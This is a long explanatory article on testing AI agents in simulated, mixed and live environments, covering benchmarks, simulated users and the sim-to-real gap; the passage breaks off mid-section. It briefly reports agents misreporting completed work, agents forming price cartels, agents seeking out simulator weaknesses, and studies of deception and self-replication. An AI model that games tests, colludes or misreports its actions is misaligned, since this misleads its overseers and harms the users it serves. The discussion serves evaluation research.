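# AI Agents in Simulated and Live Environments: How Real-World Input Changes Behaviour and What Tests Can Show

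## Simulated, live and mixed environments

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Its tools may search the web, send email, run programs or fill in forms. The agent's environment is everything outside it that supplies its input and responds to its actions. In a simulated environment, developers write the contents and responses, or a program or model generates them. Such an environment might contain a copy of a shopping site, a company with invented staff, or a customer whose messages come from a second language model. A live channel is a connection through which the agent receives input from, or acts on, people or systems that the tester does not control. Many environments combine simulated parts with live channels.

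Developers train and test most agents in simulation and then release them to real customers, websites and bank accounts. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, rely heavily on invented material. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% relied at least partly on tasks constructed by researchers. The review covers benchmarks up to 2024 for language models in general, not only for agents.

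### The agent loop

*Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of a textbook on AI, describes an agent by its inputs, which are stimuli from the environment, and its outputs, which are actions. What the agent does at any moment depends on those stimuli, its prior knowledge, its past experience, its goals and the actions available to it.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives its instructions and a record of the work so far as text, then writes a tool call, such as a search query or an order for sixty cans of cola. Software around the model, known as the harness or scaffold, carries out the call. The environment changes and returns a result, which the harness adds to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the agent stops or reaches a limit on steps.

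As the textbook points out, anything that never reaches the agent's input cannot affect its actions. A simulation that returned exactly the text the real world would have returned at every step would therefore be as good as the real world for testing. Writing those responses is the difficult part. In the university lecture *Simulated Environments and Reality*, Ammanabrolu describes a simulation as a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A* and a transition rule *T*: (*S*, *A*) → *S*, which gives the state that follows each action. If the agent is in a house and walks through an open door, the next state is "outside". A developer has to write *T* in advance, or write a program that computes it. In the real world, nobody has written *T*, and other people act while the agent is working.

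Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the parts of a test. A task has defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at a task is a trial, the full record of a trial is its transcript, and the logic that scores the trial is a grader. The outcome is the final state of the environment, which may differ from the agent's account. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The score reflects the model and the harness together. It also varies from trial to trial, so testers run several. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

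A tester infers the agent's success rate in that environment from these trials. Usually the tester also wants to make a claim about an ability, such as managing stock, and to predict how the agent will do in other environments.

### Four parts that can be simulated or live

The data an agent reads may be invented, recorded or live. Recorded data are real but fixed. For example, last year's sales figures came from real shoppers, but they are the same every time the tester runs the test.

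An event is anything that happens while the agent works, whether or not the agent caused it, such as a late delivery, a change to a website's layout or a competitor's price cut. In a simulation, a developer either schedules an event or chooses the range from which a program draws it at random. An event is unscripted if it reaches the agent without the tester having written or scheduled it.

The people in an environment may be real or simulated by formulas or language models. A simulated user is a language model prompted to play the person the agent serves.

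Consequences are the changes that the agent's actions make outside the test. A payment can move money between bank accounts or just change a number in a file that the tester later deletes.

Each of these parts can be real or simulated independently of the others. A travel-booking agent can read today's real fares for an invented passenger and write the booking to a dummy database, and a real person can shop in a mock store. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) treat openness (the use of live users, services or platforms rather than a sealed-off "sandbox") as one of several dimensions on which tests differ, and they decline to draw a hard boundary.

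Data, events and people reach an agent through input channels, and the agent's actions affect the world through output channels. A tester can connect either kind of channel to the real world without connecting the other. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten benchmarks for agents that use browsers and computers. WebArena runs its own copies of websites, so both input and output are simulated. WebVoyager gives agents read-only tasks on real websites, such as finding a piece of information. ClawBench sets tasks that would change something, such as placing an order or submitting a job application, and lets agents work on live sites up to the last step.

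It blocks the output channel at one point, the web request that would commit the action. A human annotator first completes each task to identify this request. When an agent sends a matching request, monitoring software saves its contents for grading and stops it before it reaches the site's server. In a check on all 153 tasks, the software blocked the committing request in every human run. Zhang and colleagues claim safety only for the endpoints they annotated, and left out tasks with several irreversible steps. Page loads, searches and logins still reach the real site, so the output channel remains partly open.

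Blocking an agent's output also removes the input it would have prompted. If an agent's order never reaches the shop, the agent will never read a confirmation, an out-of-stock notice or a complaint a week later.

### One shop in four stages

An agent that runs a shop illustrates what a tester gives up as each part of its environment goes live. The agent chooses products, orders stock, sets prices and tries to make a profit.

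| Stage | Data | Events | People | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented shop | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Real prices | recorded or live | mostly simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Real customers | live | largely live | customers live | simulated |
| Real money | live | live | customers and suppliers live | live |

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is close to the first row. It simulates a vending machine business with $500 in starting cash and a daily fee of $2. The program calculates what customers buy. For each product, a language model generates a usual price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. When the agent emails a wholesaler, a language model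 writes the reply.

Even this shop is mixed, because the agent finds products and wholesalers through a real search engine, and the model that writes the suppliers' replies draws on real information about those firms. If the tester replaced the search engine with a fixed catalogue and the supplier model with fixed replies, the tester would control everything except the agent's choices, including the random numbers that decide whether it rains. Difficulties would then appear only if someone added them. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the developers of the successor added adversarial suppliers and delays.

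Real data can enter the shop as records or as a live feed. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six months of sales records from 99 real vending machines to set the demand in a simulated network of 20. It then checked the demand model against eight weeks of held-back sales. Total volume came within 0.7% of the real figure. Errors for single machines in single weeks were much larger, adding up to 47% of sales, though a forecast that carried forward the previous four weeks did worse, at 56%. With such records, the tester no longer chooses which products are popular but can still replay the same shop. A live feed of wholesale prices would prevent that replay, since an agent tested in March would face different costs from one tested in April.

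Records lack data on the effects of the agent's most important decisions. AutoVend multiplies a product's attraction to customers by (*p*/*p̄*)<sup>−ε</sup>, where *p* is the agent's price, *p̄* the reference price and ε the elasticity. Shi and colleagues chose values of ε between 2.4 and 3.5 for different types of site, so a price 10% above the reference cuts a product's attraction by 20% to 28%. They acknowledge that their check did not test this response, because they ran it at reference prices. An agent that learns to set prices in AutoVend is therefore learning from an assumed customer response.

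Now suppose that office workers replace the equations but pay in tokens that the tester hands out. The tester no longer decides what customers ask for, when they come, or whether they haggle, joke or try to mislead the agent. The test also cannot be repeated exactly, because a second agent in the same office would meet customers who had already learned what worked on the first. The tester still controls the stakes, which is a weakness because people may spend tokens more freely than their own wages.

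When an agent runs a shop with real money, customers pay and suppliers ship, so the tester cannot reset the shop after a bad order. The tester can cap the budget or require a person to approve large purchases, but these measures only limit the damage. Kapoor and colleagues cite a small office shop of this kind that Anthropic ran with the testing company Andon Labs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the shop grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

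### Construct validity and external validity

Suppose the agent ends its run with a healthy profit. Psychologists and social scientists have two terms for what might be wrong with a tester's conclusions from that result.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability or tendency it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl gave the classic statement of the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), and it took hold in psychology because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. Vending-Bench is meant to measure long-term coherence, the capacity to keep acting sensibly towards a goal over thousands of steps, which also cannot be observed directly. Its score is the shop's final net worth. A poor score might instead reflect a full memory, so Backlund and Petersson compared when runs went wrong with when the model's context window (the text it can take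 in at once) filled up. They found no clear correlation, which counts against that explanation. But an agent could still lose money through one misread delivery date, or do well because it happened to choose prices that suit the formula. In AutoVend, a rule-based stock-control program with no language model beat four of the five agents, so a good score there does not require any understanding of customers.

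External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. The classic treatment is Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). EGAP's guide for social scientists, *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, frames it as whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes. For AI, *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) adds the question of whether a test shows how a system will perform once deployed, or only how it performs in the laboratory. If the vending agent makes a profit when equations simulate its customers but a loss when it sells to real office workers, the difference is the sim-to-real gap.

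When test results lack external validity, they can either overstate or understate how well an agent will perform in deployment. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fails because a step limit cuts its run short, but that might do better in deployment, where nobody imposes the limit.

The shop is a reason to keep external validity separate from construct validity, though some writers treat the first as part of the second. A simulation could measure stock-keeping very well and still predict nothing about profits in an office where customers bargain. A month of live trading in one friendly office would also be weak evidence about the agent's coherence or about the office next door. The customers, money and consequences are real, but the profit might come from three colleagues who like cola. Kapoor and colleagues argue that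 open-world evaluations, which are long real-world tasks run once or a few times and judged mainly by reading what the agent did, have better construct validity than benchmarks. They also concede that one success is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a typical attempt.

### Why simulation is the default

Live testing costs more and takes longer than simulation. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that researchers use simulated people because real ones are expensive and slow at the scale that evaluation needs. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish a simple iPhone app, the run cost about $1,000, and 97.5% of that went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Most Vending-Bench runs took five to ten hours, and the longest-lasting model got through 222 simulated days, which would have taken more than seven months in a real shop. The case for simulation is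 stronger still in training, because an agent that learns by trial and error must make many errors. Ammanabrolu compares the role of simulation in this kind of learning to that of the dataset in ordinary machine learning.

Repeating a test matters because an agent's results can vary widely between runs. Over five Vending-Bench runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged a net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. A tester with one live shop could have seen a result near either figure, with no way of knowing which was typical. Simulation also gives every model the same starting conditions. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because results can vary more between runs than between agents, and because next year's internet will hold information that this year's does not. *Establishing Best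 Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a checklist for test designers, advises against relying on websites that keep changing.

Scoring is also easier in simulation, because a program can inspect the final state of a simulated shop instantly, while a long live run requires experts to read the transcript. The simulator can also count things that a real till doesn't record. For example, AutoVend's program calculates how many customers wanted a product that had run out, and hides this figure from the agent.

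Simulation is also safer. A simulated shop can go bankrupt without harming anyone, and some questions cannot be tested responsibly in a live environment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication (an agent copying itself to other machines). None achieved high external validity. They write that high external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties under responsible research practices, because a fully realistic test would risk the harm it was meant to study. They treat this as a limit on the evidence researchers can collect and warn against reading it as a sign that the capability is absent.

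## Why environments written by developers seldom resist or surprise an agent

The control that makes simulation attractive to developers also removes many of the difficulties that an agent would meet at work.

### What developers leave out

A simulated shop can only enter states that its program can represent. The machine in Vending-Bench can run out of cola, but a customer can't jam the coin slot or tape a complaint to the glass. Such events are missing because nobody wrote them in, even if nobody decided to exclude them. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), the launch post for a benchmark discussed below, points out that simulated web pages never fail to load.

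These environments also often pause while the agent works. Researchers at Meta note in *ARE* (2025) that this is true of two widely used benchmarks, τ-bench for customer service and SWE-bench for repairing software. In a shop built this way, a price could never change between the agent reading it and placing an order.

The developer's foresight also limits the scoring, because someone has to write a rule for recognising success. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits such rules in simulated tasks for robots that handle objects, testing them on situations other than the expert demonstrations. Some rules passed runs that had not completed the task, and repairing the rules changed the success rates of robot controllers released by other researchers.

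Test designers also usually make sure that an agent can complete the task, since failure at an impossible task reveals little about the agent. In Gaia2, a benchmark that Hugging Face launched, annotators recorded a correct sequence of actions for each scenario, and in principle a person should be able to score 100%. An agent in such a test can safely assume that a missing file exists somewhere and that it will succeed if it keeps trying. Real customers, however, ask for refunds that the shop's rules forbid and for products that don't exist. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, is an exception because some of its tasks have no permitted solution. The agent passes these only if it recognises this and tells the user, so the developer still knows the right answer.

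Most objects in a simulation are there because they matter to the task. Every email in an invented inbox takes effort to write, so a message about a supplier's new bank details is probably either needed for the task or a trap. A real inbox holds thousands of messages that nobody wrote for the agent. Language models make filler easy to generate, but developers often show the model the task. In *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan their use of tools, the language model that generates the tools' output is given the name of the task and the user's request.

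Simulated people rarely have goals of their own. In a typical example, STT-Arena instructs its simulated user to keep to the profile, invent no facts, reveal withheld details only when the agent asks, and send a fixed signal once the agent has satisfied the request. Such a user can't lose interest or take their business elsewhere, and simulated users also tend to be more polite than real ones. A developer can give a character a goal, as Vending-Bench 2 does with its adversarial suppliers, but the character then has only that goal. A real supplier also has other customers and debts, and after a month of dealing with the agent knows which excuses the agent accepts.

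### When a language model plays the environment

Developers can have a language model generate the environment's responses instead of writing each one themselves. The model receives the agent's tool call and the record so far, and writes what the tool might have returned. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such simulators text world models and surveys ways of building them. Unlike a fixed program, a text world model can respond to calls that nobody anticipated, but its responses tend to fit whatever the agent has assumed.

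Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, measured the effect with ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent moves household objects around. An agent succeeded at 93% of 100 tasks in the game itself, then at 97% of the same tasks when a prompted language model replaced the game engine. When the researchers replayed the second set of actions in the game, only 3% of the tasks succeeded. In one run the agent tried to set down a tissue box with the command "put", which the game doesn't support. The game would have left the box in the agent's hands, but the language model's output described the box as in place, and all its later output was consistent with that.

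The 3% overstates the practical problem, because a replay can't adapt. An agent that saw "put" fail might have found the valid command, "move". But almost all the successes in the model's version depended on something the game would not have allowed. The effect was smaller in SciWorld, a text game about school science, where success fell from 92.5% to 45% on replay. Both games are themselves simulations, so these figures show how well a language model imitates another program, which should be easier than imitating an office.

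The likely reason is that developers train language models to continue text plausibly, and after an order to put a box on a shelf, a confirmation is more plausible than a refusal. Some simulators add to this tendency. When an agent omits the details of a call in PhGPO, the simulating model receives a list of the expected fields instead and is still asked for a realistic result. Many real services would return an error. A separate check can reject bad calls before the simulator responds. The check in *Gecko* (2026), a simulation environment, caught every call with faulty syntax but only 63% to 71% of well-formed calls with the wrong meaning, depending on which model did the checking.

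*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models simulate an environment one step at a time. Seven models were given the complete state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The 400 test cases came from 167 environments, and the researchers ran the code to obtain the right answers. The models predicted the resulting data correctly in 99% to 100% of cases where the call changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% of cases where it changed something, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. In a larger follow-up set, accuracy was 53% to 81% for calls that changed one item and 1% to 6% for calls that changed five.

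This scoring is harsh, because one wrong field fails the whole answer and some fields, such as the time the tool ran, can't be worked out from the code. Errors that an agent would not notice are more worrying. When a call should have changed at least three items and the predicted data were wrong, four of the models still got the reply right word for word 50% to 64% of the time. A shop agent would then read that its order had gone through while the simulator's stock records were wrong, and it might discover the problem many steps later or never.

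Language models simulating a tool can also be too strict. When one agent submitted three valid sightings of wildlife, three models rejected them for invalid latitudes, one of which was 38.75. A fourth rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Nothing in the tool's code would have rejected these records. A model produces what usually happens in systems of that kind, so it often agrees with the agent but sometimes adds an obstacle that the real tool doesn't have.

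Errors build on each other over several steps. In *CTE-Bench*, Zhang (2026) gave four models the code of a small service, such as a bank ledger or a shopping cart, and a record of its recent calls. Zhang then changed one detail of the code or the stored data and asked for the responses to 40 further calls. When the models had to rely on their own earlier predictions, as a simulator must, they typically made their first error at the second or third call. The best model got all 40 right in 1.2% of scenarios, and the other three never did. When given the correct earlier responses instead, the models still got only 62% to 75% of the next responses right, less than the 75.7% they would have scored by assuming that the change had no effect. Zhang switched reasoning off for most of these runs, but it helped considerably in the one model tested with it.

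Li and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on records of ALFWorld and SciWorld predict about 99% of single steps correctly, but are markedly less accurate in open-ended settings such as shopping sites. Long and colleagues instead organised records of past interactions into a reference work, and had the simulating model consult it and keep a running account of the current state. In ALFWorld, the agent's success within the simulation fell from 97% to 88%, but success on replay rose from 3% to 85%. The simulator became more faithful partly by rejecting more of the agent's attempted actions. The researchers acknowledge that it can't be more faithful than the records allow.

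### How small errors add up

If a simulator is nearly right at every step, we can derive how far its results can be from the truth. Let *e* be the largest total variation distance between the simulator's distribution over next responses and the real environment's, given the same history and action. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If *e* = 0.01, the probability of any response, or set of responses, differs by at most one percentage point between the two environments.

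Now run the same agent in both environments, with the same random choices. By a standard result in probability, the two responses at each step can be paired so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − *e*, provided that the histories have been identical so far. The histories therefore remain identical for all *H* steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)<sup>*H*</sup>. The agent can only succeed in one environment and fail in the other if the histories part at some point, so

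|*P*<sub>real</sub>(success) − *P*<sub>sim</sub>(success)| ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*H*</sup> ≤ *He*.

With *e* = 0.01 and a task of 20 steps, the bound *He* is 0.2, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time in simulation would succeed at least 60% of the time in reality. At 100 steps the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The tighter expression in the middle gives 0.63, so the real success rate could still be as low as 17%. To keep *He* below 0.05 over 1,000 steps, a simulator would need an error of less than one in 20,000 per step.

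The bound describes the worst case, in which every departure from reality decides the outcome. Many errors are harmless, and agents can recover from others, so the actual gap may be much smaller. But the bound requires the limit *e* to hold for every history the agent might produce, whereas benchmarks report averages over chosen cases. An agent that learns by trial and error may seek out situations where the simulator makes success easiest. The comparison must cover both the text the agent reads and any hidden data that success depends on.

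For a program with only one correct response, *e* is at least the simulator's average error rate. The best score in Zhang's one-step test was 75%, so *e* is at least 0.25 and the bound is uninformative after four calls. The fine-tuned models with 99% accuracy in text games are close to the example of *e* = 0.01, but even for them the bound gives a useful guarantee only on short tasks.

### Writing the difficulties in: ARE and Gaia2

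Developers can also try to add the missing difficulties to a simulation by hand. The most thorough attempt is probably Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE) platform and its benchmark, Gaia2. Gaia2 contains 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone, where the agent can use 101 tools across apps such as email, chat, calendar and shopping.

In ARE, the clock runs while the agent thinks, so slow reasoning uses up simulated time. Events can occur at a set time, after other events or when some condition holds. The agent receives notifications of some events and has to look for the rest. If it waits, the simulation skips to the next event, so a scenario that would take hours can run in minutes. Gaia2 also includes tools that fail and ambiguous requests.

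In one example from the paper, a user asks for the family's streaming password, and the agent sends a chat message to the user's mother. The user then tells the agent to forward the password to his father as soon as it arrives. While the agent is searching the chat app, the mother replies by email. To succeed, the agent must notice the email, stop searching and forward the password.

The grader in *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) ignores actions that only read information, so an agent can explore freely. It checks actions that change something against the annotators' solution for content, order and, where it matters, timing. *GAIA2* argues that inspecting only the final state would miss an agent that does damage and then repairs it.

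The best model tested, GPT-5, completed 42% of scenarios on the first attempt. According to Hugging Face, the best models had nearly solved the tasks that only required following instructions or searching. They did much worse when they had to resolve ambiguity, adapt to new events or cope with failing tools, and worst when timing mattered. Simpler simulations leave out these difficulties, so a high score on one was a poor guide to performance on the harder tasks.

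Froger and colleagues also ran the timed scenarios with the clock stopped while the agent reasoned. Models could then solve tasks they had been too slow to solve before. A benchmark that always stops the clock would have missed this weakness. The models date from 2025, so the 42% is weak evidence about current agents, but the experiment isolates an effect of the environment that doesn't depend on any one model's score.

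Much of Gaia2 remains scripted. The mother's email is scheduled, and the agent could not get it sooner by asking. The developers chose the kinds of failure that occur. A language model wrote the contents of the apps from a short description of a person, and the developers say they did not handle the more complex connections between apps. The clock stops between turns, while the agent waits for the user. The environment runs the same way each time if the starting state and random seed are the same. The grader also checks for the annotators' actions, so it may mark down a good solution that they did not foresee. ARE can connect to real apps, which would provide live input, but Gaia2's scenarios don't depend on it.

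### Simulations that surprise their makers

Simulations do sometimes produce behaviour that nobody planned. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Finally, the seekers found they could ride across the floor on top of a box, which the developers had not intended the physics to allow. Competing agents in Vending-Bench have also formed price cartels.

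Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one simulation, researchers selected virtual creatures for speed, and evolution produced tall towers that fell over. In a tournament of programs playing tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one program won by making moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to represent the enormous board, ran out of memory and crashed.

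In *Experiments versus Models* (2005), Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, draws a distinction that can help explain these cases. She describes a model as an artificial world that researchers build to represent the real one, and an experiment as a way of bringing part of the real world into the laboratory. A model can surprise its maker because its assumptions can have consequences the maker did not foresee. An experiment can also confound researchers by producing a result that existing theory can't explain, because they did not build the thing under study from that theory. Morgan concluded that experiments have more power than models to support claims about the world and to reveal new phenomena.

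The box-riding seekers surprised their developers in Morgan's sense, because their behaviour was new but followed from rules that the developers had written and could inspect. When sales fall in Vending-Bench, the cause must be in the demand formula, its inputs or the random numbers, but in a real office it may be something the tester never thought to measure, such as a free lunch two floors up.

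A language model playing a customer is harder to classify. Its replies could well puzzle a tester, because nobody wrote them and nobody can fully trace them to a set of assumptions. But working out why the model gave them might teach the tester nothing about customers.

Two philosophers of science argue that experiments are not always better evidence than simulations. Wendy Parker, in *Does Matter Really Matter?* (2009), argues that running a simulation is itself an experiment on a physical system, the computer. The tic-tac-toe tournament illustrates her point, since the memory of real machines decided the games. For Parker, a conclusion about the world depends on whether the system under study resembles the target in the relevant respects, and shared material is only one kind of resemblance. A computer model of the atmosphere, for example, is a better guide to tomorrow's weather than a laboratory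 tank of real air and water. Emily Parke, in *Experiments, Simulations, and Epistemic Privilege* (2014), argues that experiments do not in general support stronger inferences or have a greater capacity to surprise than simulations, and that the better method depends on the case.

Parker and Parke are right that calling an environment a simulation doesn't settle whether it is a good test. A simulated shop may be a good test of an agent's bookkeeping, but by Parker's own standard of relevant resemblance, it is weakest where the agent deals with people. Weather models use well-tested physics, and forecasters can compare their predictions with the weather every day. Simulated shops have no equally well-tested theory of how people bargain or lose trust. Even AutoVend's developers, who checked it against real sales, had to assume how customers respond to price changes.

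Simulation has a clear advantage in testing for rare dangers. If a criminal takes over a supplier's email account on one day in 1,000, a live trial of 100 days has less than a 10% chance of including such a day. A simulation can include the attack in every run, vary its timing and repeat it for each new model. The result shows how the agent handles the developer's version of the attack, and a real criminal may try something else. Still, if the agent pays a fraudulent invoice in a crude simulation, the developer has found a weakness.

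Predictable responses can be useful in training too. Li and colleagues describe a study in which agents trained in an environment simulated by a language model did better on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks, than agents trained in the original environment. They suggest that the simulator's signals were more consistent and therefore easier to learn from. But they also identify a recurring problem with such training: as an agent explores situations new to the simulator, the simulator's responses drift away from those of any real system.

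### How large a simulation would have to be

Even much larger simulations may not overcome these limits. In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose that in many learning problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent can't perceive the world's full state or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them. Javed and Sutton don't expect faster computers to close the gap, partly because the world also contains other agents and machines, which grow more complex as computing improves.

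Many simulated environments are simpler than the agents tested in them. Vending-Bench models its customers with a short formula, while the language model that runs the shop has billions of parameters. An agent could in principle learn everything about these customers. Success would then show that it can master a simple environment, whereas in a real shop it would have to manage without ever fully understanding its customers.

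*AI in a Vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) examines how far a tester can shrink an accurate simulation without changing what any agent could experience. The tester can merge two states of the simulated world only if no sequence of actions would ever lead to different observations. The paper also finds that no single simulation can both use the least memory and be the best for tracing a bad outcome to its cause. The method reduces the computing resources a simulation needs, but it has to start from an accurate one, and nobody has an accurate simulation of an office full of customers.

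## Simulated users compared with real people

Simulating one customer should be easier than simulating a whole office, and developers often assume that a language model can do it accurately. In 2026, two research groups tested this assumption by replacing the simulated customer with real people.

### How τ-bench works

Both groups used *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has a document of company rules, and tools that read and change a database of orders or reservations. A second language model (GPT-4 in the original version) plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see, which gives the customer an identity, a goal and preferences.

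In one retail task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The model must mention the two requests together. If the shop can grant only one, Davis prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

The simulated customer writes first. The agent can then reply or use a tool, and the customer sees only the replies. The conversation ends when the customer sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions. A program then checks whether the database matches the only final state that counts as correct, and whether the agent's messages contained every required fact. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. The shop allows one return or exchange per delivered order, so in this task the agent must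 return the bottle, leave the bed and chair alone, and tell Davis that her options would save $54.04 and $41.64.

This scoring is quick and objective, but it doesn't measure how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's rules by making the return without asking for confirmation and still score 1. The scoring also requires each task to have a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran an agent on the tasks and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguities. As a result, the simulated customers know what they want more precisely than many shoppers do.

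Newer benchmarks still simulate the customer. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents, describes a successor called τ²-bench, in which the customer can also use tools, as people do when a technician talks them through a repair. *T1-Bench* (2026) generates entire service conversations without human involvement.

### What a simulated customer volunteers

Suppose the simulated Mei Davis starts by asking to return the bottle and exchange the bed and chair. The agent looks up the order, sees that the rules allow either the return or the exchange but not both, and tells her how much each would save her. She chooses the return, and the agent scores 1.

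A real customer who wanted the same things might start with "can i swap a pet bed for a cheaper one". The agent finds the order, offers the cheapest bed, gets her agreement and makes the exchange. The customer then mentions the bottle, and the agent has to refuse because the order can be changed only once. She has lost the larger saving, and the agent scores 0. A more careful agent would have asked what else she wanted before making the exchange. The simulated conversation doesn't test this, because the simulated customer was instructed to mention both requests together.

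*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example from its recordings. The agent asked a person returning an air purifier for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number. The person typed only the name and ZIP code. The lookup failed, so the person gave a user ID. When the agent then asked which order it was, the person replied "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and answered every part of the same request, saying it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message, and the conversation took three turns. Some of the difference was luck, since the agent found the simulated customer's order on the first attempt.

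### 451 people in the simulator's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each covered every task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". As the customer, GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Just 1% of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% for people. It also proposed a different approach more than twice as often as people did, while people complained more often. The researchers counted these reactions by keyword across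 all messages, so the figures don't show how customers respond to a particular mistake.

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues devised the User-Sim Index (USI), the average of six scores out of 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

D1 to D4 cover communication style, the amount and timing of information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is the average of the scores for several measures. A measure with the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people scores 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*), which is 100 when the two are equal. On this scale, GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48 and its rate of short messages about 7.

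ECE stands for expected calibration error. To calculate it, the researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and, for each band, take the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. They then average these differences, weighting each band by its number of tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

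DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index among the models, at (45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 74.3 + 88.1) / 6 = 76.0. When the researchers compared the groups of people with one another, the groups scored 92.7. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The index combines how a simulator sounds with how well it predicts success, and a simulator can score well on one but poorly on the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.086, close to the 0.081 found between groups of people, but its overall index was only 61.9. One of the style measures counts dashes, which probably matter little to an agent. A tester who only wants to predict success rates should therefore look at ECE before the overall index, and Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the components separately.

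Simulated users also rated agents more favourably than real people did. After each conversation, people answered a survey about the agent, and language models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1, the model examined most closely, rated the agent higher than people did by 55% of the scale for how human it seemed and by 18% for overall performance. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

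τ-bench's own reward was a poor guide to people's opinions. People judged 70.6% of the runs that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of the runs that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of qualities such as efficiency hardly differed between the two groups of runs.

These figures don't necessarily mean that the reward was wrong that often. Customers can't see the database, so they may leave happy without knowing that a refund went to the wrong card. They may also report that a task failed when the agent was right to refuse their request. Of the runs that people marked as blocked by company policy, 81% had received a reward of 1. Later audits also found errors in some of the tasks. Still, a high τ-bench score is weak evidence that customers would be satisfied.

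### Customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That gap of nearly nine points could easily be mistaken for a difference between two agents. The researchers could not tell how much of it arose because the newer model had seen the benchmark in training.

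The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 participants in most groups. Each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks. There were three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times out of five, from zero to five, the agent had succeeded with GPT-4o as the customer. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

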